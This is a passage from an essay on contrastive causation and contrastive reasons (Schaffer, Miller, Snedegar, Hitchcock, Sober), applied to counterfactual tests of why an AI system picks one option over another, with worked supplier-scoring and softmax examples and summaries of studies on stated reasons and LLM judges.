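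One response is that the serve and the awkward serve are two different events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) explains why some philosophers find this excessive. Socrates's drinking *hemlock* at dusk caused his death, but his drinking hemlock *at dusk* did not, so we would have to distinguish two drinkings that differ only in which words we stress. Donald Davidson proposed instead that causation holds between events however we describe them, and that only explanation depends on the description. Schaffer also treats the serve as one event, but makes causal claims about it relative to alternatives. McEnroe's being tense rather than calm caused him to serve awkwardly rather than gracefully, but it did not cause him to serve rather than stand still. Davidson and Schaffer disagree about whether the alternatives belong to causation or to explanation,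 but a tester who wants to report why a system made a choice needs them on either view.

It is also hard to see how an absence could be a cause. Suppose Don is climbing a rock face and survives because he does not fall. A fall that never happened has no location and cannot push anything. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré suggested that a negative statement describes what did happen by contrasting it with something else. On this approach, Don's not falling is his clinging to the rock, and the claim is that clinging rather than falling caused him to survive rather than die. In the same way, a gardener's napping rather than watering the plants can cause them to die rather than live.

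The puzzle about transitivity is whether a cause of an event's cause is always a cause of the event. Lewis's theory of causation implies that it is. As Andreas and Günther explain in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Lewis counts C as a cause of E if a chain runs from C to E in which each event makes a difference to the next. But suppose that Tom puts potassium salt in a fireplace and Dick throws in a match. The salt turns the fire purple, and the fire spreads and kills Harry. The salt caused the purple fire, and the purple fire caused Harry's death, but the salt does not seem to have caused his death.

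With the alternatives added, salt rather than no salt caused a purple fire rather than an ordinary one, and a purple fire rather than no fire caused Harry to die rather than live. We cannot join these claims into a chain, because the purple fire has a different alternative in each. Cei Maslen, who defended a contrastive account of causation in 2004, also applied contrasts to transitivity.

Another case is harder to handle with contrasts. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder's rolling rather than staying put caused the hiker to duck rather than walk on, and ducking rather than walking on caused the hiker to survive rather than die. This time the alternatives match, since both claims contrast ducking with walking on. But if the boulder had stayed put, the hiker would have survived anyway, so by Schaffer's rough test the boulder's rolling did not cause the survival.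 The chain fails because ducking saves the hiker only if the boulder is rolling, and the alternative in the first claim is that it stays put.

Some philosophers would resist the conclusion that causation is intransitive. Broadbent's *Causes of causes* (2010) notes that some think transitivity is necessary for distinguishing causes from redundant events that cause nothing, and that causal relations do seem to combine along a chain. According to *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, puzzles like these arise because people use "cause" for both of the concepts in its title. If so, a counterfactual test tests for difference-making, since it compares what happens with and without a change.

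### Two objections

One objection is that ordinary causal claims, such as "lightning caused the fire", seem complete without naming any alternatives. Schaffer replies that the context supplies them. To a forest ranger, lightning caused the fire and oxygen was a background condition. But in an example from Hilary Putnam, visitors from Venus see the fire and blame an atmosphere full of oxygen, because they have in mind an atmosphere without it, an alternative the rangers never consider.

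Defenders of the two-place view can say that oxygen was a cause and that the rangers simply find it irrelevant. Schaffer doubts this, because an irrelevant truth does not sound false. He uses Kierkegaard's example of a madman who keeps repeating "Bang! The earth is round!" Listeners may think him mad, but they do not conclude that the earth is not round. Yet people do deny that oxygen caused the fire, or that tension caused McEnroe to serve. If the claim about oxygen were merely misleading, adding "but I don't mean that lightning played no role" should fix it, but it does not. Schaffer does not regard these arguments as decisive.

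Schaffer also admits that he cannot explain how context supplies two sets of alternatives. Suppose a king ate some soup and died, and people are asking whether the two events are connected. Nobody is wondering what else the king might have eaten or what else might have happened to him. Schaffer suggests that a causal claim might always raise the question "What happened, and why?", which would supply alternatives for both the effect and the cause, but he has found no independent linguistic evidence for this. The difficulty is about how listeners recover alternatives that speakers leave out, so it does not arise in a counterfactual test, where the tester has to choose the alternatives and can report them.

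The other objection is that too many absences count as causes. When the gardener naps and the plants die, the plants would also have lived if the queen had watered them. By Schaffer's rough test, the queen's attending to royal business rather than watering the plants caused them to die rather than live, which hardly anyone would accept.

Schaffer's 2005 theory separates what makes a causal claim true from what makes it appropriate. Dependence makes the claim about the queen true, but the claim is inappropriate because nobody regards her watering the plants as a live possibility. This reply is vulnerable to his own later argument about oxygen, since people think the claim about the queen is false, not just irrelevant. Other philosophers, including Peter Menzies and Ned Hall, treat causal claims as relative to what is normal. This gives the right result, since gardeners normally water plants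 and queens do not, but it makes causation depend partly on expectations. As Hitchcock (2007) reports, philosophers disagree about whether omissions can be causes, with Lewis and Schaffer holding that they can and Helen Beebee that they cannot. Botterill and Lavelle, in *The Absent Relata Problem*, reject the solutions of Beebee, Schaffer and Phil Dowe. They recommend starting from contrastive causal explanation and also investigating the processes that actually produce the effect.

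The same problem affects tests of AI systems. Every prompt lacks countless sentences that would have changed the answer. If adding "never recommend Alder" makes the assistant recommend Birch, the absence of that sentence is a difference-maker for the original recommendation, but it explains very little about why the assistant chose Alder. The four-place form requires the tester to state this comparison but does not rule it out, so the choice of a reference value needs its own justification.

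### Structural causal models

Researchers often use structural causal models to work out what depends on what. Such a model has variables, each with a range of possible values, and equations that give the value of one variable in terms of others. The equations determine the values of the endogenous variables, while the values of the exogenous variables come from outside the model.

The hiker's case needs four variables. U is exogenous and is 1 if something sets the boulder rolling. B is 1 if the boulder rolls, D is 1 if the hiker ducks, and S is 1 if the hiker survives. Otherwise, each is 0. The equations are:

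- B = U
- D = B
- S = 1 if B = 0 or D = 1, and otherwise S = 0.

If U is 1, the boulder rolls, the hiker ducks and the hiker survives. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. If we set D to 0, B is still 1, so S becomes 0 and the hiker dies. Ducking rather than walking on therefore caused the hiker to survive rather than die. If we instead set B to 0, D becomes 0 but S remains 1, so the boulder made a difference to the ducking but not to the survival. We can derive both results from the equations without assuming that causation is transitive.

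In this approach, causes and effects are usually values of variables, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so specifying a variable's range also specifies the alternatives to its actual value. Schaffer points out that we choose the variables and their ranges, but the equations are supposed to describe objective facts about what would lead to what. Two testers can therefore choose different alternatives and reach different verdicts without either being mistaken.

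### "Why P rather than Q?" and "Why P but Q?"

The computer scientist Tim Miller uses structural causal models to define two kinds of contrastive question. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, starts with a definition of an actual cause from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A set of values is an actual cause of an event if three conditions hold:

1. The variables have those values and the event occurs.
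2. Changing the values would prevent the event, perhaps while some other variables stay at their actual values.
3. No smaller set of values meets the second condition.

A partial cause is any part of an actual cause.

Miller calls "Why P rather than Q?" a counterfactual question. It concerns a single situation in which P happened and Q, which is incompatible with P, did not. The answer pairs the actual values of some variables with alternative values of the same variables. The actual values must be a partial cause of P, and the alternative values must be a partial cause of Q in some hypothetical situation that the model allows. Every variable must differ between the two sides, which is Miller's version of Lipton's difference condition. The pair must also be as large as possible, so that it leaves out no relevant difference.

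"Why P but Q?" is a bi-factual question, meaning that P happened in one situation and Q in another. The definition is simpler because it doesn't require imagining a situation in which Q happens. One side of the pair is a partial cause of P in the first situation, and the other is a partial cause of Q in the second. The two situations can also involve different models, as when an updated system gives a new answer to an old question. The difference may then lie in an equation rather than in an input.

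Miller's example is a simple program that identifies small creatures from their features.

| Output | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

The program answers "Unknown" for any other combination. The model describes the program, not the animals. A real bee's genes make it a bee, but the stinger and wings in the image make the program answer "Bee".

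Suppose the program classifies an image as a bee, and someone asks why it answered "Bee" rather than "Fly". The explanation is that the bee has a stinger, which a fly lacks, and four wings, where a fly has two. The six legs are an actual cause of the answer "Bee", since any other number would have prevented it, but they do not belong in this explanation because a fly also has six legs. If someone has two images and asks why the program called one a bee but the other a fly, the same two differences explain it.

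If we remove only the bee's stinger, or change only its wings or only its legs, the program answers "Unknown", because the new combination of features is not in the table. To get the answer "Fly", we have to remove the stinger and reduce the wings to two. A tester who records only whether the answer changes will conclude that the legs, stinger and wings all matter, while a tester who asks why the answer is "Bee" rather than "Fly" will find that no single feature makes the difference, but the stinger and wings together do. Both are right, because the first has in effect tested "Bee" against "Unknown".

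In another of Miller's examples, changing one thing at a time has no effect. An extended program checks its output against a person's label for the image, and the check passes if the two agree or if either is "Unknown". An unlabelled image shows a spider with seven legs, so the program answers "Unknown" and the check passes. If we give the spider its eighth leg, the check still passes because there is no label. If we add a label instead, it still passes because the output is "Unknown". The check fails only if we change both so that the output and the label disagree. The cause of the pass is therefore the seven legs and the missing label together. Similarly, if an assistant has two separate instructions to favour Alder, removing either one alone could leave its answer unchanged.

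### What a counterfactual test claims

A tester usually begins with a counterfactual question about why the system chose one option rather than another. The tester can then run a second prompt that differs from the first in only one consideration. The system may choose the other option this time, so the tester can ask a bi-factual question about the two actual cases.

Let c be the actual value of the consideration, c* its reference value, e the option chosen and e* the foil. For a system whose answers do not vary from run to run, a positive result amounts to this:

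*Given this system, this menu and the rest of this prompt, the system chooses e when the consideration has the value c, and chooses e\* when an intervention sets it to c\*. The consideration's being c rather than c\* therefore caused the system to choose e rather than e\*.*

The second choice has to be e*, not just something other than e. If the assistant recommends Alder at its actual price and refuses to answer when the price is 20% higher, the price affected the response, but it did not make the difference between recommending Alder and recommending Birch. The result also does not show what the assistant would do if the price were 5% higher or if Cedar were among the options.

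When the system draws its answers at random, the corresponding claim is about odds. With the menu and the rest of the prompt unchanged, the consideration's being c rather than c* favoured e over e* if

log[p(e | c) / p(e* | c)] − log[p(e | c*) / p(e* | c*)] > 0,

where p(e | c) is the probability that the system chooses e when the consideration has the value c. This is a weaker claim than the one for a system with fixed answers, because the odds can move towards Birch while Alder remains the likelier choice.

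## Reasons for choosing one option rather than another

A cause of a choice need not be a reason for it, so even a causal claim that specifies the alternatives does not establish the agent's reason. Some philosophers think that reasons are relative to alternatives too. They have developed this view mainly for justifying reasons, the considerations that count in favour of an act. Suppose Ana is deciding how to get to work. Her health is a reason to cycle rather than drive, but if running would do her just as much good, her health is not a reason to cycle rather than run.

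Contrastivism about reasons is the view that all reasons are relative to a set of alternatives. On the traditional view, being a reason is a relation between a consideration and an act. Contrastivists include the alternatives, so the full claim is "r is a reason to do A out of the set Q". For example, Ana's health is a reason to cycle out of the set {cycle, drive}, but not out of {cycle, run}.

Snedegar's *Reason Claims and Contrastivism about Reasons* starts with an example from another contrastivist, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Your birthday is a reason for me to bake you a chocolate cake rather than no cake, but not a reason to bake a chocolate cake rather than a lemon one. This is puzzling if reasons simply favour acts, because the birthday would then either favour baking the chocolate cake or not, whatever the alternative.

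People usually give reasons without naming the alternatives, as in "your health is a reason to cycle". Snedegar thinks the context then supplies a set of alternatives, often the options under discussion. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks no set is the right one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism*, he recommends suspending judgement about claims that do not name their alternatives. In *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory* (2025), Sinnott-Armstrong raises a similar difficulty for Alastair Norcross, who assesses acts by comparing them with "the appropriate alternative". Testers can avoid this dispute by naming the alternatives they used.

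Nearly everyone agrees that what we have reason to do can depend on which options are available. Contrastivists also claim that, even when the available options are fixed, a consideration can be a reason relative to some of them and not others. Snedegar (2013), in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, illustrates the difference with someone who wants to pick the brightest of three colours. Colour A looks brighter than colour B only when colour C is also in view. Taking C away changes how A and B look, whereas leaving C in view but ignoring it as an option changes only the comparison. A tester who deletes Cedar from a prompt makes both changes, because the assistant can no longer choose Cedar and is also processing a different text, which may affect how it treats Alder and Birch.

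### Plain reasons and their strengths

The main rival view is that there are plain reasons for each act, and that these vary in strength. On this view, calling health a reason to cycle rather than drive means that it is a stronger reason to cycle than to drive. This easily explains the cake example, since a birthday is an equally strong reason to bake either cake and a weaker reason, if any, to bake none.

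Snedegar's objection is that "rather than" does not normally mean "more strongly than". In "Bob went to the store rather than to the gym", it means something like "and not". He therefore thinks that a believer in plain reasons should read "r is a reason for A rather than B" in one of two ways:

- r is a reason for A and is not a reason for B;
- r is a reason for A and is a reason not to do B.

He argues that neither reading works. Suppose he lives twenty miles from campus and does not want to wear himself out. The distance is a reason to drive rather than cycle, and also a reason to cycle rather than run. On both readings, the claim about cycling and running implies that the distance is a reason to cycle. On the first reading, the claim about driving and cycling implies that the distance is not a reason to cycle, which is a contradiction. On the second reading, it implies that the distance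 is also a reason not to cycle.

One fact can count both for and against an act if it bears on two aims, so that last result is not a contradiction. In a case from Jonathan Dancy, a woman's good looks are a reason for a man to talk to her and, because he fears a snub, a reason not to. But in the campus case the only aim is to avoid getting tired, and Snedegar finds it very implausible that a single aim could make the same fact count both ways.

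This argument defeats the two "and not" readings but raises only a grammatical problem for the reading in terms of strength. That problem is not serious, because someone who believes in plain reasons can stop claiming to capture what "rather than" means and still explain which options a consideration favours most. Snedegar also allows for a "shallow" contrastivism, on which considerations favour acts to various degrees whatever the alternatives, and we use the word "reason" to compare those degrees. Shallow contrastivists and people who believe in plain reasons of different strengths can agree about how far health favours cycling, running and driving, and disagree only about when to call health a reason. Snedegar prefers "deep" contrastivism, which denies that considerations favour acts independently of the alternatives.

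His other argument is stronger. Many theories hold that a consideration is a reason for an act if it explains why the act would promote some aim, such as satisfying a desire. Promoting an aim means serving it better than something else would, so anyone who believes in plain reasons has to say what that something else is.

Mark Schroeder holds that we have a reason to do something when it would serve an aim better than doing nothing. But we sometimes have a reason to do nothing, and doing nothing can't serve an aim better than itself. Another view compares the action with whatever the person would otherwise have done. Snedegar tests this view with a case from Behrends and DiPaolo. Debbie can push one of three buttons. Buttons A and B would satisfy a desire of hers, and button C would not. She pushes A, but would have pushed B if she hadn't. Pushing A served her desire no better than pushing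 B would have, so on this view the desire gave her no reason to push A. Yet it plainly gave her a reason to push A rather than C.

Averaging over the alternatives does not solve the problem. Suppose Snedegar wants Thai food and might go to any of three restaurants:

| Restaurant | Chance that he goes there | Chance of Thai food if he does |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 90% |
| Second | 30% | 20% |
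| Third | 10% | 0% |

If he does not go to the second, his chance of getting Thai food is 0.6 × 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 77%. Going there would give him only a 20% chance, so his desire for Thai food gives him no reason to go there, although it is clearly a reason to go there rather than to the third.

Someone who believes in plain reasons can set a lower standard, on which an aim gives a reason for any option that serves it better than at least one other option. Snedegar objects that the same aim would then give a reason both for and against an option in the middle of the ranking. But this objection works only if being worse than some other option counts as a reason against. Someone who thinks reasons vary in strength can deny that and say that if running is healthier than cycling, Ana's health gives her a strong reason to run and a weaker reason to cycle.

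### What happens when the set of options grows

Snedegar defines reasons for and against an option as follows:

- r is a reason *for* A out of a set if, for some aim, r explains why A serves that aim better than every other option in the set does.
- r is a reason *against* A out of a set if, for some aim, r explains why at least one other option in the set serves that aim better than A does.

He derives two rules from these definitions. The first is that removing options never destroys a reason for an option that remains. If Bill's high blood pressure is a reason to order fish out of fish, pork and beef, it is still a reason to order fish when the restaurant runs out of pork. The second is that adding options never destroys a reason against an option, though it can destroy a reason for one, as Ana's case shows.

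| Options | Contrastivism, using Snedegar's definitions | Plain reasons with strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle or drive | Health is a reason to cycle and a reason against driving | Health is a stronger reason to cycle than to drive |
| Cycle or run, equally healthy | Health is not a reason for or against either | Health is an equally strong reason for each |
| Cycle or run, equally healthy, or drive | Health is a reason against driving, but not a reason to cycle or to run | Health is an equally strong reason to cycle and to run, and a weaker reason, if any, to drive |
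| Cycle, run, which is now healthier, or drive | Health is a reason to run and a reason against the other two | Health is the strongest reason to run and a weaker reason to cycle |

The third row is awkward for contrastivists, because Ana's health counts against driving without favouring either of the other options. Snedegar admits that this is "a bit counterintuitive". He replies that her health is still a reason to cycle rather than drive and to run rather than drive. It is also a reason to cycle or run when the set is {cycle or run, drive}.

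He could avoid the problem by counting health as a reason for any option that does at least as well as all the others and better than some. Ana's health would then be a reason to cycle when all three options are available. But if driving became unavailable, her health would stop being a reason to cycle, which breaks the rule about removing options. The rival view avoids this difficulty because, on that view, a reason to cycle stays equally strong when options are added or removed.

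The two views are more similar than they look, though. If a consideration is a reason to jog rather than walk and to walk rather than drive, and both reasons serve the same aim, contrastivists need to guarantee that it is also a reason to jog rather than drive. Snedegar does this by assuming that each aim ranks the options in the same way whichever set they belong to. The rival view can use the same ranking. Snedegar later developed his theory in a book, *Contrastive Reasons*. In a review with the same title, Lillehammer (2017) found it unclear what difference it makes to call a consideration a weak reason rather than no reason at all.

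How finely a set divides the options also matters. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review an important book, but if she accepts the invitation she will almost certainly never write the review. Her procrastination is a reason to decline out of {decline, accept}. Snedegar thinks it is not a reason to decline out of {decline, accept and write, accept and don't write}, because accepting and writing would be best. An assistant choosing between "recommend a supplier" and "recommend nobody" might therefore have different reasons if the menu listed the suppliers by name.

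### Reasons that favour both options

On either view, a consideration that favours two options equally gives no reason to choose one of them rather than the other. This matters for motivating reasons too, because an agent can act for a reason that favours something else just as much. Suppose that Ana cycles to work for the sake of her health but believes that running would be just as good for her. A tester offers her only those two options, convinces her that neither has any effect on her health and finds that she still cycles. We can then argue as follows:

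1. Ana chose to cycle for the sake of her health.
2. Her health favoured running just as much.
3. A test of cycling against running finds that her health made no difference.
4. Therefore, a null result, in which changing a consideration leaves the choice unchanged, does not show that the consideration was not the agent's reason.

A single case is enough to support the conclusion, because the conclusion only denies a general rule. It follows from the first and third premises alone, and the second explains how both can be true. Lipton's variant of the Monash case, in which Oxford also invited Lewis, has the same structure, since Monash's invitation could be among his reasons for going there without explaining why he went there rather than to Oxford.

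The first premise needs support from something other than the test. In Ana's case, we might learn that she would have driven if she had not cared about her health. The same approach works for an AI system. Its "reason" here means a consideration on which its choice depended. Suppose a prompt tells the assistant to keep costs down, and that Alder and Birch are equally cheap while Cedar is faster but more expensive. Removing the instruction may not change the assistant's choice between Alder and Birch. The tester can then replace Birch with Cedar. If the assistant chooses Alder with the instruction and Cedar without it, its choice of Alder over Cedar depended on the instruction. If the tester finds no such dependence with any set of options, they have no grounds for the first premise.

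A contrastivist would say that the first premise is incomplete, because Ana's health was her reason to cycle rather than drive, but not her reason to cycle rather than run. If the premise is about cycling rather than running, it is false. If it is about cycling rather than driving, it is true, but the tester did not offer Ana the option of driving. The conclusion then becomes narrower: a null result against one foil does not rule out a consideration as the reason for choosing the same option over another foil. A tester still cannot dismiss a consideration after trying only one foil.

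The second premise has to be about how much weight Ana gives to her health in each case, not about how healthy the two options really are. If she wrongly thinks that cycling is healthier, her health could affect her choice even though the two options are equally healthy. For the same reason, a tester who gives two suppliers the same price cannot assume that a model will respond equally to both. The weights need not match exactly for a test to find no difference. If the instruction to keep costs down adds 2 to Alder's logit and 1.8 to Birch's, removing it reduces the log-odds of Alder against Birch by only 0.2, which a small sample of answers would be unlikely to reveal.

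The third premise depends on which answers the tester allows or counts. It is true here because the only options are cycling and running. If Ana could also drive, and would do so once she stopped caring about her health, the tester would see a change. A null result can also occur when the second premise is false, for example if Ana enjoys cycling so much that she would do it anyway.

A null result can still be evidence against a proposed reason. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the instruction to save money was the assistant's reason. The test would show an effect 80% of the time if it was, and never if it was not. After a null result, the probability that the instruction was the reason falls to about 17%. But if the tester knows that the instruction favours Alder and Birch equally, the test would show no effect either way, so the probability stays at 50%.

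### Tie-breakers

A consideration can also make a difference without being what most people would call the reason. Suppose Ana thinks cycling and running are equally good, and she cycles to work because her bicycle is by the door. If it were in the cellar, she would run. The bicycle's position made the difference, but if a colleague asked why she cycles to work, "because my bicycle is by the door" would be an odd answer. "For my health" would be better, even though her health did not affect her choice between cycling and running.

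The colleague is probably asking why she cycles rather than drives, and the bicycle's position does not explain that. It would have been a good answer if the colleague had asked why she cycles rather than runs. People may also be reluctant to call it her reason because it matters so little to her. It affected the outcome only because the other considerations were almost balanced. When two options are close enough, every consideration that favours the chosen option can look decisive.

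Measuring the odds shows how small such an effect is. Suppose that moving Alder down the list changes its log-odds against Birch from 0.1 to −0.1. The more likely answer changes from Alder to Birch, but the probability of "Alder" falls only from about 52.5% to 47.5%.

Something that has only a small effect on a choice could still be a motivating reason. If Ana notices the bicycle and counts its convenience as a point in favour of cycling, the convenience is a weak motivating reason. If seeing the bicycle prompts her to cycle without any such thought, its position is only an explanatory reason. Moving the bicycle changes what she does in both cases, so the test cannot distinguish them. In a more extreme example from Elzein (2018), *The demand for contrastive explanations*, someone tampers with Niyah's brain and forces her to choose A. The tampering explains why she chose A rather than B, but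 it is not her reason for doing so.

Elzein thinks that difficult decisions raise a related problem. If someone wants a beer but also wants to stay sober, these desires are a poor guide to what she will do. Even if the laws of physics determine that she orders the beer, and so explain why she ordered it rather than abstaining, we may not be able to explain this in terms of her reasons, motives or character.

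### What follows for acting for a reason

A consideration can be an agent's reason, in the ordinary sense of acting for a reason, even if it makes no difference to the choice between two particular options. A consideration that isn't the agent's reason can also affect that choice, so when a test shows that a consideration made a difference, we still need evidence that it guided the agent before we can call it the motivating reason for choosing the first option rather than the second.

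Some contrastivists would reject the appeal to an ordinary sense, because they think that once we know why Ana cycled rather than ran and why she cycled rather than drove, there is no further question about what "the" reason was. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar complaint about obligation, in which someone accepts that she ought to take the bus rather than drive but still wants to know whether she ought to take the bus. It suggests that contrastivists can reply by giving a special status to certain sets of options, such as everything the person could do. A tester could do the same, but would have to list all the options that matter.

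Andrew Jordan objects to the view that reasons are relative to a set of alternatives. He argues that a virtuous person whose pet is sick simply takes it to the vet without considering alternatives, so her reasons do not seem to be relative to a set. The encyclopedia replies that this is a problem only if the set must consist of options the agent is considering. But if Jordan is right about such cases, a test that presents an agent with alternatives may change how it decides, and so may not reveal why it acted when it had none in mind.

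Michael Almeida and Mark Bernstein would object that a reason shared by both options does not explain enough. According to Elzein, they argue that a person has control over an act only if something explains why she did it rather than the alternative. Ana's health would have explained her choice equally well if she had run.

### Choices that nothing determined

Suppose Ana's reasons, and everything else about her and her past, were compatible with both cycling and running. According to the objection from luck, which Elzein traces to Alfred Mele among others, nothing about Ana then explains why she cycled rather than ran, so her choice was just luck. Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, replies that if we can explain undetermined outcomes at all, as most philosophers of science accept, we can also explain why one happened rather than another. As Elzein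 describes his reply, Ana had reasons for both options, but her reasons for cycling were the ones that caused her choice. Lipton's difference condition would rule out this explanation, because her equally strong reasons for running correspond to her reasons for cycling. Hitchcock's own test is whether a factor changes the probability of the fact, given that either the fact or the foil occurs. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, considers this test too weak and requires the explanation to make the fact more probable than the foil. Suppose an assistant must answer "Alder" or "Birch", an instruction raises the probability of "Birch" from 10% to 27%, and the assistant answers "Birch". The instruction then helps to explain why the assistant answered "Birch" rather than "Alder" by Hitchcock's test, but not by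 Sober's, because "Alder" was still the more likely answer.

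## How a counterfactual test fixes its alternatives

Two testers with the same data can disagree about whether an instruction explains a choice because they apply different standards, as Hitchcock and Sober do, or because they built different alternatives into their tests. Alternatives enter a counterfactual test through the menu, the reference value, the measure of the output and the conditions held fixed. The measure can be whether the choice changes, the probability of the chosen option, or the log-odds of that option against one other option, and it determines which foils the result reflects. The fixed conditions include the instructions, the order of the options and every other consideration. They matter because the effect of one consideration can depend on the level of another.

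### One winner and three rivals

Suppose a purchasing system scores suppliers on price, speed and safety and picks the option with the highest total. A cheaper supplier gets a higher price score. The system can also buy nothing, which always scores 15, so a supplier needs more than 15 points to be chosen.

| Option | Price | Speed | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 |
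| Birch | 6 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Cedar | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Buying nothing | – | – | – | 15 |

To find out why the system chooses Alder, we delete one consideration at a time by setting it to zero for every supplier. The next table shows Alder's lead over each rival after each deletion. A negative lead means the system would choose the rival if it had only those two options.

| Consideration deleted | Lead over Birch | Lead over Cedar | Lead over buying nothing |
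|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Price | 4 | 5 | −3 |
| Speed | −1 | 4 | −4 |
| Safety | 3 | −1 | −4 |

If Birch is the only rival, only deleting speed reverses the choice. If Cedar is the only rival, only deleting safety reverses it. If the alternative is to buy nothing, deleting any one of the three considerations reverses it. The system and its scores are the same in each test.

In a system that adds up scores, deleting a consideration reverses the choice when the winner's advantage on that consideration is larger than its overall lead. Alder beats Birch by 4 points on speed and by 3 overall, so deleting speed reverses the choice. The two tie on safety, so deleting safety cannot reverse it, however heavily the system weights safety.

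Alder is more expensive than Birch and Cedar, so price counts against it when it is compared with either of them, and deleting price increases its lead. Compared with buying nothing, Alder gains 5 points from its price score and loses without them. A tester who asks whether price was a reason for choosing Alder can therefore get "yes", "no" or "it was a reason against", depending on which alternatives the test includes.

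Offering all the options at once does not settle which considerations are the system's reasons, because the result depends on whether the system may decline to buy. If it can choose any of the three suppliers or buy nothing, deleting any one of speed, safety and price makes it buy nothing, so all three appear to be reasons. If it must choose a supplier, deleting speed makes it choose Birch, deleting safety makes it choose Cedar, and deleting price changes nothing, so price does not appear to be a reason.

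### What replaces the consideration

Deletion is only one choice of reference value. Suppose Alder competes with buying nothing and the tester raises Alder's price. If the price score falls to 4, Alder still wins 16 to 15. At 3 the options tie, and at 2 Alder loses 14 to 15. A tester who tried a small price rise would report that price made no difference, and one who tried a larger rise would report that it did.

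The result also depends on whose price changes. Deleting price for every supplier tests whether the system would still choose Alder if it ignored price. The table shows that it would, because Alder stays ahead of Birch. Lowering only Alder's price score tests whether the system would still choose Alder if Alder cost more. With Birch's price score left at 6, Alder ties with Birch when its own price score falls to 2 and loses at 1, so a large enough price rise would change the choice.

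Testing a language model is more complicated because it has no column of scores for a tester to blank out. If the tester deletes Alder's price from the prompt, the model may guess a price or treat its absence as a bad sign. A blank is also a reference value, and its effect is harder to predict than that of a stated price.

### The foil hidden in a probability

So far the measure has been whether the choice changes. We can use the other measures by treating the totals as logits. The softmax function then gives probabilities of about 83% for Alder, 11% for buying nothing, 4% for Birch and 1.5% for Cedar.

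Deleting price while all four options are available changes the system's most likely choice from Alder to buying nothing. Alder's probability falls from 83% to about 5%, but its log-odds against Birch rise from 3 to 4 (from odds of about 20 to 1 to about 55 to 1). Price therefore strongly favoured Alder when measured by Alder's probability, but counted against it when measured by its odds against Birch.

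The probability of Alder looks like a neutral measure because it names no rival. In fact it combines all the rivals, and we can work out in what proportions. Let x(j) be option j's score on one consideration, let w be the weight the system gives that consideration (1 in this example), and let z(j) be option j's total. From the softmax formula,

log P(A) = z(A) − log[exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(n))].

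If we change w slightly, z(j) changes at the rate x(j). Differentiating the logarithm on the right gives an average of those rates, in which each option counts in proportion to its probability:

d log P(A) / dw = x(A) − Σ P(j) x(j),

where the sum runs over every option, including A. Since the probabilities add up to 1, we can write x(A) as Σ P(j) x(A) and combine the terms:

d log P(A) / dw = Σ P(j) [x(A) − x(j)].

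Each bracket is the pairwise contrast between A and another option j, which is also the rate at which the log-odds of A against j change with w. So the gradient of log P(A) is the average of these contrasts, each weighted by the probability of j. A's contrast with itself is zero. The terms for Alder are as follows.

| Consideration | From Birch | From Cedar | From buying nothing | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
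| Price | −0.041 | −0.015 | 0.562 | 0.51 |
| Speed | 0.165 | 0 | 0.675 | 0.84 |
| Safety | 0 | 0.076 | 0.675 | 0.75 |

Most of each total comes from the option of buying nothing, which is the most likely alternative. A tester who reports these figures as the answer to "why Alder?" has mostly answered "why Alder rather than nothing?". If we remove that option, the gradients become about −0.06 for price, 0.19 for speed and 0.09 for safety. The sign for price reverses, although the suppliers haven't changed.

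These gradients describe only small changes. If we extrapolated the gradient for price to a complete deletion, we would expect log P(A) to fall by about 0.5, but it actually falls by about 2.9. As Alder's total drops, buying nothing becomes more probable and its contrast gets more weight in the average, so the hidden foil changes during the test.

When a language model picks its next token, the alternatives include every token in its vocabulary. If the main rival to "Alder" is "I", as in "I would recommend Alder", then the probability of "Alder" depends partly on whether the answer begins with a name, as well as on which name the model picks. Contrastive saliency methods avoid this by measuring a token's log-odds against one specified alternative, which here would be another name.

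### Measures that disagree

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, compared two measures on the same edits. Rastogi asked open models to pick one of several candidates, such as films, from short profiles, and then to name a candidate they had ruled out and say what its profile lacked. Rastogi then added either the missing fact or, as a control, an irrelevant sentence of about the same length to the rejected candidate's profile, and asked again.

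In a test with three models and four candidates, adding the missing fact led a model to choose the edited candidate in 25 items where adding the control sentence did not, and the reverse happened in 7. This is evidence that the stated reason had some influence on the choice, although the effect was weaker when Rastogi compared only items in which the fact and the control read about equally smoothly.

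The two measures often gave opposite results when Rastogi varied which candidate's profile was edited. With six candidates to choose from, Rastogi put the same irrelevant sentence either in the rejected candidate's profile or in that of a candidate the model had never mentioned. In 36 items, the model switched to the edited candidate only when the sentence was in the rejected candidate's profile, and in 9 items only when it was in the unmentioned candidate's. Rastogi also forced a one-letter answer and read the probability of the edited candidate. On that measure, the sentence had less effect for the rejected candidate than for the unmentioned one, by 2.6 percentage points on average. The two measures agreed in direction on all six comparisons of content but disagreed on four of the six comparisons of location. Rastogi tested three explanations for the disagreement, and none held up.

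Detecting a changed choice requires a rule for identifying the choice in the model's response. In 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, Rastogi's first extraction program returned a candidate that the model had just rejected. Correcting this error reduced the number of statistically significant results among the twelve main comparisons from six to four.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap between measures when they used language models to judge other models' answers. The judge either compared two answers or scored each one separately from 1 to 7. Rewriting the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its content, reversed about 35% of the direct comparisons but only about 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, the judges declared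 a tie in 2% to 7% of comparisons but gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases.

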